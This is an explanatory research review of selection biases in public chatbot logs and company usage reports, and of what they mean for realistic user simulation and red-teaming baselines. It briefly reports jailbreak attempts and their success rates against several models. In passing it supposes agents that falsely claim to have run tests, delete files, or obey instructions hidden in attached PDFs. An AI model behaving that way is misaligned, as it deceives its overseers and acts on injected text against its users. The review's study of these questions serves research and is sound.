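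Visitors to WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M could also know from notices that researchers were recording them. Yan and colleagues argue that this makes people behave in more socially acceptable ways than they would in private. The notices are documented, but their effect on behaviour is a guess. The limited evidence does not support it, since a moderation tool flagged user messages in WildChat about twice as often as in ShareChat. Anonymity may have outweighed the feeling of being watched, or ShareChat's rate may be lower because people don't share their most embarrassing chats. A notice could also change who is in the log rather than how they write, for example if a person with a worrying medical symptom reads it and closes the page.

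Shared links introduce a different problem. Users decide whether to share a conversation after it ends, so how it went can affect whether it enters ShareChat. WildChat could log everything a consenting visitor typed, regardless of how the conversation went. Suppose 10% of conversations go badly, and people share 2 in every 1,000 good ones but 1 in every 1,000 bad ones. Bad conversations would then make up 0.1 / (0.1 + 1.8), or 5.3%, of the shared collection, about half the true 10%. People also enjoy sharing a chatbot's ridiculous mistakes, which would raise the figure. It is well documented that users choose what to share, but nobody has shown which kind of choice is more common.

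This affects one of ShareChat's own results. Yan and colleagues had a language model judge whether each user request had a satisfactory answer, and found that ChatGPT fully met 83% of them and Perplexity 67%. The gap could mean that ChatGPT serves people better, but it could also mean that ChatGPT users share conversations only when the answers were good, while Perplexity users share search results less selectively.

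ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations average 5.28 turns, about twice the average in WildChat's first release. People may prefer to share their longer conversations, or people with a ChatGPT account may talk for longer than visitors to WildChat's free demo. Researchers deciding how long simulated conversations should be can't tell from these logs which explanation is right.

### What people used the chatbots for

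Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and Anthropic's Claude.ai traffic, so the three can be compared. Coding made up 15–25% of conversations in each, but the other large uses differed sharply.

In a large share of WildChat conversations, users described a picture and asked the chatbot to write a detailed prompt for Midjourney, an image generator. These requests made up most of a top-level category that Clio titled "Generate diverse digital content and marketing materials", so someone who read only the category names could easily mistake WildChat's users for marketers. LMSYS-Chat-1M had more conversations that tested what models could do and what they would refuse. On Claude.ai, writing, research and education each made up 6–10% of conversations, behind web and mobile development.

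These differences could mislead a comparison of simulated and real users. Suppose a researcher builds simulated conversations that match Claude.ai's mix of tasks exactly, then compares them with WildChat. The simulation would appear to lack an important group, users who want Midjourney prompts, but adding them would make it a worse model of Claude.ai.

The comparison is better evidence that the sources differ than of how much they differ. Clio builds its categories from the conversations it receives, so the top-level categories for one dataset do not match those for another. The datasets also cover different periods, as the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations are from 2023 and the general sample from Claude.ai is from October 2024.

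Even the share of coding depends heavily on who labels the conversations. Zhao and colleagues put it at 6.7% for WildChat, which is far below Clio's range, and sampling error in 1,000 conversations would explain only about 1.5 percentage points of the gap. Their classifier used only the first message of English conversations, and its broad categories may have put some technical requests elsewhere. The disagreement is reversed for LMSYS-Chat-1M, where Zheng and colleagues conclude that most questions concern coding and software. A simulation should be compared with these logs only after the same classifier has labelled both.

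### A few people with many conversations

A task can be common in a log without being common among its users. Thousands of Midjourney requests could come from thousands of people or from a few dozen frequent users, and Clio's published shares do not distinguish between the two cases.

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, show how concentrated use can be. They started with 211,414 WildChat sessions that opened with a request for the chatbot to do something rather than a plain factual question. They then removed everyone with three sessions or fewer, which left 7,955 users and 139,535 sessions. Of these users, 2,032 (26%) had at least 10 sessions over at least 15 days, and they produced 59,017 (42%) of the remaining sessions.

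Those percentages make usage look more evenly spread than it was, because the filter removed the lightest users. If nothing else was filtered, the 71,879 removed sessions came from at least 23,960 people with at most three sessions each. With these people included, the 2,032 regular users are at most 6.4% of all users but produced 28% of the sessions.

The regulars averaged 29 sessions each, but their median was 14, so some must have had far more than the average. In a baseline that samples conversations at random, one person's habits, such as pasting the same instructions at the start of every chat, could appear hundreds of times. Counting the distinct IP addresses behind each pattern would catch many of these cases, though IP addresses identify people only roughly.

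### How they compare with chatbot users at large

The logs contain almost no information about users. WildChat records a country, sometimes a state, and the browser's language settings. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a language label for each conversation but no country. ShareChat has a user count only for its Perplexity conversations, which came from 4,763 users. None of them records age, gender, education or occupation.

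The most detailed evidence about chatbot users comes from OpenAI. The working paper *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analysed usage on consumer plans, and OpenAI has published regular updates since. These sources cover only ChatGPT, but they show how much its users have changed since the logs began.

The gender mix of ChatGPT's users has changed the most. Quartz, citing the working paper, reported that about 80% of users had typically masculine first names when ChatGPT launched. Among users whose names could be classified, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% by July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. It was still over half in early 2026, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). Even if WildChat had been a perfect sample of ChatGPT's users in January 2024,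 it would now underrepresent women. The gap is larger if Hugging Face drew an unusually male audience, as seems likely.

The effect of the gender mix on a realism claim depends on how differently men and women use chatbots. Suppose women ask for a particular kind of advice in 30% of their conversations and men in 20% of theirs. Going from 37% to 52% women would raise the overall share of these conversations by 1.5 percentage points (0.15 × 10). That is small compared with the differences in tasks between the logs, so correcting for gender alone would probably not fix much. The correction would matter more for a behaviour that one group hardly ever shows.

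Adults under 26 sent 46% of the messages in the working paper's data. In OpenAI's figures for early 2026, people under 35 still sent the largest share, though older users were catching up. It is unknown whether WildChat's users were older or younger. Neither source has much information about teenagers, because OpenAI leaves out users with a declared age under 18, and people of any age could have used WildChat's free chatbots without the data showing their age.

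The mismatch in country and language is much easier to see. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English, and that the leading ones are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. In WildChat's first release, the leading ones are Chinese and Russian, and Spanish makes up only 2.7% of turns. In ShareChat, Japanese is second to English with 18% of conversations, and every other language has less than 3%. Japanese may rank so high because Japanese speakers post links in public more readily than others, or because the Internet Archive is better at finding the places where they do.

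India is perhaps the most serious omission. It is one of ChatGPT's largest markets, and OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* reports that Indian users are noticeably younger than the global average. Zhao and colleagues list nine countries in WildChat in descending order, down to Canada with 1.9% of IP addresses, and India is not among them. If these are the nine largest, as the ordering suggests, India supplied less than 1.9%. WildChat therefore has very little data for checking whether a simulation meant to represent ChatGPT users worldwide is realistic for Indian users.

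Occupation is the hardest characteristic to compare. Chatterji and colleagues found that work-related use is more common among educated people in highly paid professions. In computing and mathematical jobs, 57% of messages were about work, according to United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If IT workers really are overrepresented in WildChat, a larger share of its conversations should be work-related than in ChatGPT as a whole. Checking this would require labelling both sets of conversations with the same classifier, and even finding a larger share would not show who the WildChat users were.

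Some people mention their age or job in a conversation, but this is a poor substitute for recorded demographics. People who volunteer such details probably differ from those who don't, and some are playing a character or writing for somebody else. The logs also don't record which other chatbots a person used. Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity attracted conversations people would avoid on a site that requires registration. If so, the same person may have taken ordinary questions to ChatGPT and only the awkward ones to WildChat. Their WildChat conversations would then be unrepresentative of their chatbot use, even if their age and job were known.

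OpenAI's figures also have gaps. Its gender estimates count only first names that belong to one gender more than 95% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Data dictionary*, and its ages are whatever users entered. OpenAI (2026) also excludes people who opted out of having their data used for training. The data leave out business accounts and the Codex coding agent, so OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that business and technical uses are probably underrepresented. A survey could ask a random sample of adults directly about their age, job and education, but it would describe chatbot users and not their conversations.

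### Conversations with older models

Most of the first WildChat release and all of LMSYS-Chat-1M record people talking to models that were weak by current standards. This also affects what the users wrote, because each user message after the first responds to the model's previous reply. If GPT-3.5 misunderstands a request, the user rephrases it or complains, which they would have no reason to do with a better model.

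The complaint rate in an old log depends partly on how often old models failed. If simulated users talking to a current model complain less, they may be too agreeable, a known fault of language models playing users, or they may have less to complain about. A researcher cannot separate these explanations unless the simulated users also talk to the old model.

People's wording may depend on the model too. Zhu and colleagues found that regular WildChat users settled on a small set of phrases within their first few sessions. Phrases from those sessions recurred 5 to 50 times more often than otherwise expected. When users switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to experiment again. Someone who has since used several generations of models may write quite differently from a GPT-3.5 user in 2023, even for the same task.

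ChatGPT's users and uses have also changed. Quartz reported that technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT use to about 5%. OpenAI thinks technical work is now shifting to coding agents, which its consumer figures exclude. OpenAI also found that users with recent accounts were sending 50% more messages a day six months after signing up and had doubled the number of different tasks they had tried. Many of WildChat's visitors never came back often enough to have a comparable history.

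Older conversations suit some research questions better. Zhu and colleagues count WildChat's early dates as an advantage because they wanted to study how people with little or no chatbot experience explore a chatbot. Conversations from 2026 would be a worse baseline for that question because so few users are now new to chatbots.

The later WildChat release is better for claims about current use, since 53% of its conversations are with GPT-4o and only 18% with GPT-3.5. But its newest conversations are from July 2025, and ShareChat's are from October 2025. OpenAI's usage data continue to September 2026 but contain no transcripts, so outside researchers have to combine older conversations with newer percentages. Each conversation in the later WildChat release has a model name and a date, so researchers can easily drop the 853,691 with GPT-3.5 and keep the most recent months, but the same filter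 would remove every conversation in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

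## Jailbreak hobbyists, model testers and explicit content

People have good reasons to choose a free, anonymous chatbot if they want to test what it will refuse, *jailbreak* it (get it to produce something its developer has tried to prevent) or have it write erotic stories. Such people are probably much more common in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M than in most products' traffic. This matters most when researchers use these logs as a baseline for red-teaming.

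### Why people who test limits use these services

Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity made WildChat more toxic, but their evidence is thin. They point to Hacker News, a technology forum where anonymity and toxicity sometimes go together. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, add that WildChat's chatbots lacked the usage limits of an ordinary account, and that some visitors may have come to push the model towards explicit or prohibited content. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, warn that people may have deliberately brought sensitive or disallowed tasks to WildChat to mask their activity or to keep OpenAI from banning their IP addresses. These motives are all plausible, but nobody asked visitors why they used WildChat.

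The evidence from LMSYS-Chat-1M is better, because the models on that site had very different restrictions. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, measured the share of each model's English conversations in which OpenAI's Moderation tool had flagged a user's message as harassment or hate. The share ranged from 0.54% for claude-1 to 7.21% for fastchat-t5-3b, a small open model. Most of this difference was already present in the first message, where the rate ranged from 0.20% to 7.03%, compared with 0.34% to 2.26% in later messages. Users send the first message before the model has replied, so the model can't have provoked it. Zeng and colleagues therefore conclude that the less restricted models attracted more hostile users.

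The log doesn't record whether users chose their model, and the same people may have written differently to different models. Repeated opening messages inflate the range, but removing duplicates still leaves a fifteenfold difference. Zheng and colleagues report similarly uneven rates. About 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B contain a flagged user message, compared with 3% for Vicuna-13B, the site's default. A researcher who takes only one model's conversations from this log therefore also selects a particular group of users.

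### How much of each log is toxic

*Toxic* here means text that an automatic classifier has labelled as, for example, sexual, violent, hateful or harassing. The main classifiers are OpenAI's Moderation tool and the open-source Detoxify.

| Log | What the researchers counted | Classifier | Share flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first full release | User turns | Detoxify | 8.12% | Zhao and colleagues |
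| WildChat, first full release | User turns | OpenAI Moderation | 6.05% | Zhao and colleagues |
| WildChat, first full release | User turns | Either | 10.46% | Zhao and colleagues |
| WildChat, first full release | User turns | Both | 3.73% | Zhao and colleagues |
| WildChat, English part | Conversations with any flagged turn | Either | 17% | Gupta and colleagues |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, English part | User turns | OpenAI Moderation | 3.65% | Zeng and colleagues |
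| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Conversations with any flagged message | OpenAI Moderation | 5.4% | Zheng and colleagues |
| ShareChat | Conversations with flagged user text | Depends on the classifier | 6.8–9.7% | Yan and colleagues |

WildChat seems to be more toxic than LMSYS-Chat-1M, but comparing 17% with 5.4% exaggerates the difference, because the WildChat figure counts conversations flagged by either of two classifiers. It is fairer to compare the share of user turns flagged, which was 6.05% in WildChat and 3.65% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, although the languages differ. ShareChat's overall figure combines services with very different toxicity rates, such as 3–4% for Perplexity and 11–13% for Grok.

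The classifiers often disagree. Both flagged only about a third of the WildChat user turns that either one flagged. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, works out to about 0.49. Zhao and colleagues checked turns that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each classifier misses many toxic turns.

In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zeng and colleagues compared the Moderation tool's harassment and hate labels with their own detector, a list of text patterns for insults, threats and jailbreak attempts aimed at the assistant. Agreement was low (kappa = 0.12), largely because the two measure different things. Of 223 turns that the Moderation tool flagged and the patterns missed, only 8.1% were directed at the assistant. Most of the others asked it to produce toxic content. Counting every Moderation category, at least one detector flagged 4.96%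 of user turns, but Zeng and colleagues estimate that only 0.90% contained mistreatment of the assistant. They warn against treating these figures as rates for deployed chatbots generally.

Sexual content accounts for 89% of the user turns that the Moderation tool flagged in WildChat. Gupta and colleagues had a language model label 573,453 English conversations and found that 34% asked for fiction and 10% were sexually explicit. Nine in ten of the explicit conversations were also fiction. Only 2% of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Keeping one conversation per user cuts fiction's share from 34% to 7.1%, and presumably reduces the share of explicit content in a similar way. A high toxicity rate is therefore weak evidence that a log contains many different attackers.

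Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M and got a large cluster titled "Generate extreme sexual, hateful, and abusive content". Zheng and colleagues had earlier used a different method, in which three of 20 topics contained unsafe content. Clio groups conversations by what the user asked for, so the cluster could include both people testing a model and people who wanted the material. Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz read 500 highly toxic conversations from the same log for *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) and found that users had mostly requested or provoked the toxic content. The cluster is therefore better evidence of who visited the site than of what its models did unprompted.

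### What people disclosed in WildChat

Many of WildChat's visitors used it as an ordinary assistant and told it a lot about themselves. Mireshghallah and colleagues ran a commercial detector on 5,000 English conversations, at most one per IP address, and found personal information in over 70% of queries, including about half of requests for translation. They then used GPT-4 to label sensitive topics that such detectors miss, including sexual preferences and drug use, and found them in almost 15%. People pasted private emails word for word and asked for help with job and visa applications.

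The 70% figure may be too high, because names in a story may be invented and the detector sometimes mistook computer code for web addresses or organisations. The 15% figure would also be too high for other chatbots if people saved their sensitive tasks for WildChat.

### Two opposite errors in red-teaming

A baseline with many testers can make a crude adversarial simulation look realistic. For example, an auditor might open every conversation by bluntly demanding forbidden content, and a judge might prefer its transcript 50% of the time when the real transcript is also a blunt demand and 10% of the time when the real one is ordinary. The same simulation would then have a realism win rate of 18% if blunt demands made up 20% of the baseline, but 10.4% if they made up 1%. Using LMSYS-Chat-1M as the baseline is especially likely to raise such an auditor's win rate, because Zeng and colleagues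 found that jailbreak attempts were concentrated in the first message, while insults and threats built up over a session.

Testers also inflate estimates of misuse. If attacks make up 5% of a log's conversations but 0.5% of a product's, and the model resists them equally well in both, successful attacks will be ten times as common in the log as in the product. Outsiders have little data to check such estimates against. For example, according to Gupta and colleagues, recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention erotic content.

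These logs may also contain too few of the people with whom chatbots fail slowly. For example, a chatbot might come to endorse a lonely person's false beliefs over several weeks. Such a person seems more likely to confide in a chatbot they already use, which may have their earlier conversations, than in a demo on Hugging Face.

Some vulnerable people did use WildChat, but long conversations with them are scarce. Emotions and mental health appear to come up in 0.7% to 4.1% of conversations in Mireshghallah and colleagues' sample, and only 3.7% of all WildChat conversations have more than ten turns. If topic and length are unrelated, only about 150 to 870 of the 573,453 English conversations are both long and about emotions or mental health. A realistic simulation of a vulnerable user would therefore resemble few conversations in the log. A researcher might reject it as unrealistic while accepting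 a simulation of a blunt attacker.

### Cleaning a log is also selection

Researchers often remove adversarial and explicit conversations before they analyse a log, which limits the conclusions they can draw. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) started with 478,498 English WildChat conversations. They dropped those in which the model had refused immediately and those tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, then drew 100,000 at random from the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 judged that 63% of the sample contained a failure, and that in 79% of these the user gave no overt sign of a problem.

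Potts and Sudhof probably began with a version of WildChat that already left out toxic conversations. Gupta and colleagues report a total of 573,453 English conversations, of which 94,870 were labelled toxic. Removing those leaves 478,583, only 85 more than Potts and Sudhof's starting number.

The exclusions suit the study's main question, which is how often ordinary requests go wrong without the user complaining. Counting failures among jailbreak attempts would make little sense here, because a refusal disappoints the user but is what the developer wanted. But the 63% is not a failure rate for WildChat as a whole, and the sample can't be used to estimate how common misuse is or how well models resist it.

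Dropping immediate refusals could also affect the 79% figure, although Potts and Sudhof say the refusals mostly came from invalid input. For example, adding 5,000 refusals to the sample's 62,557 failures would lower the invisible share to 73% if every refused user complained and raise it to 80% if none did. Potts and Sudhof describe the exclusions in their methods but don't discuss them as limitations.

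Removing toxic conversations also reduces fiction's share of English WildChat from 34% to 27%, by Gupta and colleagues' counts. It can remove people in distress too, because the Moderation tool has a category for self-harm. A filter meant to remove attackers and erotica could therefore worsen the shortage of vulnerable users.

The effect is larger in the later WildChat release. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that the standard version leaves out 1.54 million toxic conversations, about a third of the full set. The dataset card for *WildChat-4.8M-Full* recommends the standard version for most uses. Even the full version excludes about 61,000 conversations that the Moderation tool flagged as sexual content involving minors.

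*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) starts from the non-toxic version and filters it further. For example, it drops every conversation that mentions any of four video game characters, because one prolific user wrote about them so often. This filtering is reasonable for training a simulator to sound like an ordinary user, but it makes the remaining conversations a poor baseline for red-teaming.

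Filters for repeated text can remove people attempting jailbreaks along with automated scripts. Schneider and colleagues excluded messages that looked automated, which reduced 777,000 English LMSYS conversations to 295,000. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* reports that filtering out common opening phrases reduced the later WildChat release from 1,016,665 conversations to 247,830. Scripts probably produced many of these repeats, but people also copy jailbreak prompts from the internet, so repetition alone doesn't show that a message was automated. Zhao and colleagues found seven popular jailbreak prompts 9,845 times in WildChat, from up to 1,297 users.

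### When it helps to have too many attackers

An excess of attackers helps someone who wants to collect attacks and doesn't need to know how common they are. For example, a type of attack might appear in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary conversations but 1 of every 5,000 in a public log. A random sample of 10,000 ordinary conversations would have about a 10% chance of including at least one example, compared with 86% for a sample of the same size from the log.

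Zheng and colleagues kept unsafe conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M so that researchers could study them. They picked five jailbreak attempts against each of ten models and tested several models on the resulting 50 conversations. The attempts succeeded 16% of the time against Llama-2-13B-chat and 74% against Alpaca-13B. Every model faced the same attempts, so this is a fair comparison of how well they resisted them, however rare such attempts are in ordinary use. But they chose these 50 attempts for their strength, so Alpaca-13B would not necessarily fail in 74% of all attacks, let alone 74% of all conversations.

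LMSYS's *ToxicChat* (2023) tests moderation tools on real user messages from the same site. Four researchers labelled a random sample of conversations from April 2023. The dataset covers only the first exchange of each conversation, so it is unsuitable for studying attacks that develop over several turns.

A collection of attacks still needs variety, and these logs have less of it than their size suggests. Zeng and colleagues' detector flagged 6,403 turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M as jailbreak attempts, but these contained only 2,199 distinct texts. Much of the flagged content is sexual, and someone planning a serious fraud has little reason to use a website that publishes its conversations. A collection drawn from these logs will therefore probably contain many attempts to obtain erotica and few examples of more dangerous misuse.

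## What companies' own logs leave out

Companies have far more conversations than any public log, and their users came for a product rather than a research demo. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes public datasets as skewed towards "more casual use". But companies remove some conversations before analysing the rest, because of privacy settings, business contracts and technical limits, and each removal can cause selection bias. Outsiders have little to check the results against. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that almost everything known about ChatGPT use comes from OpenAI's aggregate reports.

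### What each sample covers

For their working paper on ChatGPT use, Chatterji and colleagues sampled messages from the Free, Plus and Pro plans. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports a sample of 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations, all by logged-in adults. OpenAI now publishes regular figures called Signals. A version of its *Download data and methodology* covering data to December 2025 describes a sample of 100,000 conversations a month. The figures OpenAI published in October 2026 also cover the Go plan.

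Anthropic's main source is its Economic Index, a series of reports on what people do with Claude. The January 2026 edition, *Economic primitives*, covers Claude.ai and the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. iAfrica reports that this edition used a million interactions from each. According to captions reproduced by MarketNews, the Claude.ai data covers only the Free, Pro and Max plans. The June 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) adds Claude Code and Cowork, a product for longer tasks that Claude does largely on its own. Anthropic also ran a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies of Claude use, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the data.

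| Source | Sample | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | About 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, August 2025 to March 2026 | Users who opted out of model improvement, Temporary Chats, employees, Enterprise, API, Codex, chats with attachments |
| Chatterji and colleagues | 1.58 million ChatGPT messages, May 2024 to mid-2025 | Opted-out, logged-out, under-18 and banned users; business plans |
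| OpenAI, Signals | 1.8 million ChatGPT conversations, July 2024 to December 2025 | Opted-out users, declared under-18s, deleted chats, deactivated and banned accounts, Enterprise |
| Tamkin and colleagues | 1 million Claude.ai conversations, October 2024 | Team, Enterprise, API and zero-retention customers |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | 1 million Claude.ai interactions and 1 million API calls, November 2025 | Claude.ai business plans; API traffic that reaches Claude through other companies |
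| Anthropic, June 2026 | Continuous sample of chat, Cowork, Claude Code and API use, including April and May 2026 | API traffic that reaches Claude through other companies |
| Anthropic, August 2026 pilot | About 250,000 conversations for each of three studies, April to May 2026 | Team, Enterprise and API customers; Claude Code users who had not opted in to model improvement |

Some of these exclusions were deliberate. Tamkin and colleagues wanted to study how individuals use Claude, so they had good reason to leave out businesses. Other exclusions came from technical limits. Williams and colleagues dropped chats with attachments because their software could not yet process them.

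### Privacy settings and closed accounts

Simple arithmetic shows how much an exclusion can matter. If a company removes a share w of the conversations in the target population, the error in any percentage it reports is

error = w × (rate in what remains − rate in what it removed)

Suppose 20% of conversations come from people who opted out, and 15% of those conversations concern health, compared with 10% of the rest. The true share of health conversations is 11%, but the company reports 10% from the remaining conversations. The error cannot exceed the share of conversations removed, so removing 2% of conversations cannot change any percentage by more than 2 points.

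That limit is of little use to someone studying rare behaviour. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations contain a particular kind of misuse, and 500 of those are among 20,000 Temporary Chats. If the company excludes the Temporary Chats, it finds 500 cases in 980,000 conversations, or 0.051%, which is about half the true rate of 0.1%.

Many people who worry about privacy may never open the settings page, so opting out may be a poor sign of who has secrets. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users and found a "stark disconnect" between their privacy concerns and their behaviour. Lawyers and doctors who handle other people's information seem more likely than most to opt out, so OpenAI's samples probably underrepresent confidential professional work. This is an inference, and the effect could be small.

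Opting out has a different effect at Anthropic. In the pilot, Anthropic mentions an opt-in requirement for Claude Code but not for Claude.ai chats. The coding sample may therefore underrepresent cautious users in a way that the chat samples do not.

Temporary Chats are probably a more unusual group. According to OpenAI's help page on data controls, they don't appear in a user's history or create memories, and OpenAI deletes them after 30 days and may review them only to monitor for abuse. Someone asking about an embarrassing symptom, sharing a computer with family or trying a jailbreak has an obvious reason to use one. But people also use them for ordinary reasons, such as getting an answer that earlier chats haven't influenced. Leaving them out most likely understates how common sensitive topics and misuse are, though nobody has published a comparison.

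The direction of the bias is clearest when companies exclude banned accounts. Companies ban people for breaking their rules, so the exclusion removes the misuse they detected. The Signals figures are therefore a poor source for the share of ChatGPT users who try to misuse it. The effect of excluding deleted chats is harder to judge, because people delete chats that embarrass them as well as chats that didn't help. If many were deleted because they didn't help, the remaining chats make the product look more helpful than it was.

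Some information about misuse can also disappear after the analysis. In Anthropic's pilot, staff reviewed each group of similar conversations before sharing its description with the researchers. They redacted or removed groups containing between 3.0% and 4.3% of the conversations in each study. Anthropic redacted descriptions of how users got round its safeguards but shared most descriptions of what those users were trying to do. This is a sensible precaution, but red-teamers need the redacted descriptions to check whether simulated attackers use realistic methods.

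Removing under-18s probably reduces the share of homework and role-play conversations, although teenagers who gave a false age are still in the data. Chatterji and colleagues included only logged-in users, which probably excluded many people with a single quick question. These are guesses about the direction of each effect, and no measurements support them.

### Business customers and the API

The difference between consumer and API use is one of the few that a company has measured. Anthropic's September 2025 Economic Index classified 77% of API use as *automation*, meaning that the user handed over a task with little further input, compared with about 50% of Claude.ai use. Coding made up 44% of API traffic and 36% of Claude.ai use, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. Office and administrative tasks were also more common in the API, while education and writing were less common.

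Leaving out the API therefore distorts some figures much more than others. If the API and Claude.ai had equal numbers of conversations, coding would be 40% of the total and automation about 64%, which are 4 and 14 points above their shares on Claude.ai. The actual split may be far from equal, so these numbers are only illustrative.

The more basic problem for a realism baseline is that much API traffic has no human user to imitate. A program might send Claude the same instructions thousands of times a night with a different invoice each time, and comparing a simulated person with that traffic would make little sense. But a customer typing into an airline's support window may also be using a model through the API, and a sample of consumer chats leaves that customer out. A researcher who wants to simulate customer service needs the airline's logs, or at least API conversations with human users.

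The API figures are weak evidence about employees on Team and Enterprise plans. Most of these employees presumably type into a chat window much as consumers do, but with more internal documents and less personal conversation. OpenAI's warning about business use in Signals indicates the direction of the bias but not its size.

### Agent sessions and attached files

Chat samples also leave out a growing share of what models do on their own. Anthropic compared how people write blog posts in chat or Cowork with how they write them in Claude Code. It found that the requests were similar, but the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of exchange, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt.

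A simulated user who sent 13 messages about a blog post could therefore be typical of chat but very unusual in Claude Code. The missing sessions also allow different kinds of failure. An agent that works for an hour after one instruction might delete a file or claim to have run a test when it hadn't, with no user message to interrupt it. A baseline of chats would contain few such cases, and probably too many in which a person spots a mistake and corrects it.

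The mix of tasks and models also depends on the product. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that, in a study of how researchers use Claude, data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions. In the June 2026 Economic Index, 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of chat and Cowork conversations used Opus, the most capable group of models in the comparison. Pooling logs from these products would mix differences between users with differences between models.

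Even studies of agents exclude some sessions. Anthropic's report on coding expertise used only interactive Claude Code sessions, about 400,000 of them from about 235,000 people, so it can't show what happens when a script starts the agent and nobody is watching.

Less is known about the effect of dropping attachments. People attach contracts, spreadsheets and photographs of homework, so Williams and colleagues' sample probably contains too little work with documents. It would also miss failures that happen only with a file, such as misreading a table or obeying an instruction hidden in a PDF. Conversations in which users paste the text remain in the sample, but pasting is awkward for a long document and impossible for a photograph.

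### Why two companies' figures disagree

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage figures and warns that they come from different populations, products, periods and sets of categories. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, the period covered by *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026). Technical help, a category whose largest part is programming, made up about 5% of ChatGPT messages in mid-2025.

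The dates explain very little of this, since Claude.ai's figure for coding was already 36% in the September 2025 report. The unit of sampling doesn't seem to explain much either. According to OpenAI, Chatterji and colleagues took a uniform sample of conversations and picked one random message from each, so long conversations did not get much extra weight. Signals samples messages directly, and OpenAI warns that this makes some of Signals' percentages differ from the paper's for the same activity.

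People use Claude.ai for work more than they use ChatGPT for work, and the effect of this can be calculated. By mid-2025 about 27% of ChatGPT messages were about work. Technical help was 10% of those work messages and 5.1% of all messages, so it must have been about 3.3% of the rest:

(5.1 − 0.27 × 10) / 0.73 = 3.3

On Claude.ai in February 2026, 42% of conversations were personal and 12% were coursework, which leaves 46% for work. Giving ChatGPT the same proportion of work would raise its share of technical help to

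0.46 × 10 + 0.54 × 3.3 = 6.4%

The larger proportion of work use on Claude.ai explains only 1.3 points of a 30-point gap. Even if every ChatGPT message had been about work, only 10% of them would have been for technical help.

Differences in definitions could explain much more. Anthropic matches conversations to the tasks of real occupations, while OpenAI sorts messages by topic. A question about why a printer won't connect might count as a computing task in Anthropic's system and as how-to advice in OpenAI's. Zhao and colleagues put coding at 6.7% of WildChat, while Tamkin and colleagues put it at 15–25%, which gives a rough idea of how much labels can matter. If the two companies' labels differed by the same factor, ChatGPT's 6.4% would become 14–24% under Anthropic's labels, still leaving a gap of 11 to 21 points.

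The rest is most likely because different people use the two products, or because the same people use Claude for code and ChatGPT for recipes. Anthropic's 2026 survey supports the first possibility. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers. However, respondents chose whether to answer, and Anthropic dropped those with fewer than five sessions, so the true share among Claude users could be lower. The calculation is rough, but it shows that neither company necessarily made a mistake.

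Figures for emotional use are even more sensitive to definitions. Chatterji and colleagues put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used 15 different topics, including "Emotional Support & Empathy", "Casual Conversation & Small Talk" and "Advice & Suggestions". A question about how to comfort a grieving friend could plausibly be classed as emotional support or advice. The study also averaged over users, while Chatterji and colleagues counted messages. It was an experiment that gave some participants personal topics to discuss every day, so only the group with no assigned topics provides much evidence of what people choose to talk about.

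The classifiers also read different amounts of text. In the experiment, one model summarised each conversation in a sentence and another chose a topic from the summary, which could easily omit a brief mention of loneliness in a long chat about tax. The Signals classifier reads a message with up to ten earlier ones, cutting each to 5,000 characters. Because OpenAI's researchers don't read private messages, they checked the classifiers against human labels on WildChat. WildChat has so few Spanish-speaking or Indian users that the classifiers' accuracy on those groups in ChatGPT is uncertain.

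### Questions to ask about "real traffic"

A statement such as "in real traffic, 2% of conversations are about mental health" needs several more details before anyone can use it to judge a simulation:

- Which products and plans does "traffic" include? Anthropic's June 2026 report uses "Claude conversations" for chat and Cowork together, so a change from earlier reports could come from adding Cowork.
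- What share of conversations did the company remove, and why? If it gives no share, the size of the possible error is unknown.
- Did the sample include banned accounts, deleted chats and temporary chats? This matters most for claims about misuse or sensitive subjects.
- Is the figure a share of users, conversations or messages, and does it cover all of them or only those about work?
- What did the classifier read, what labels could it choose from, and whose conversations did people use to check it?
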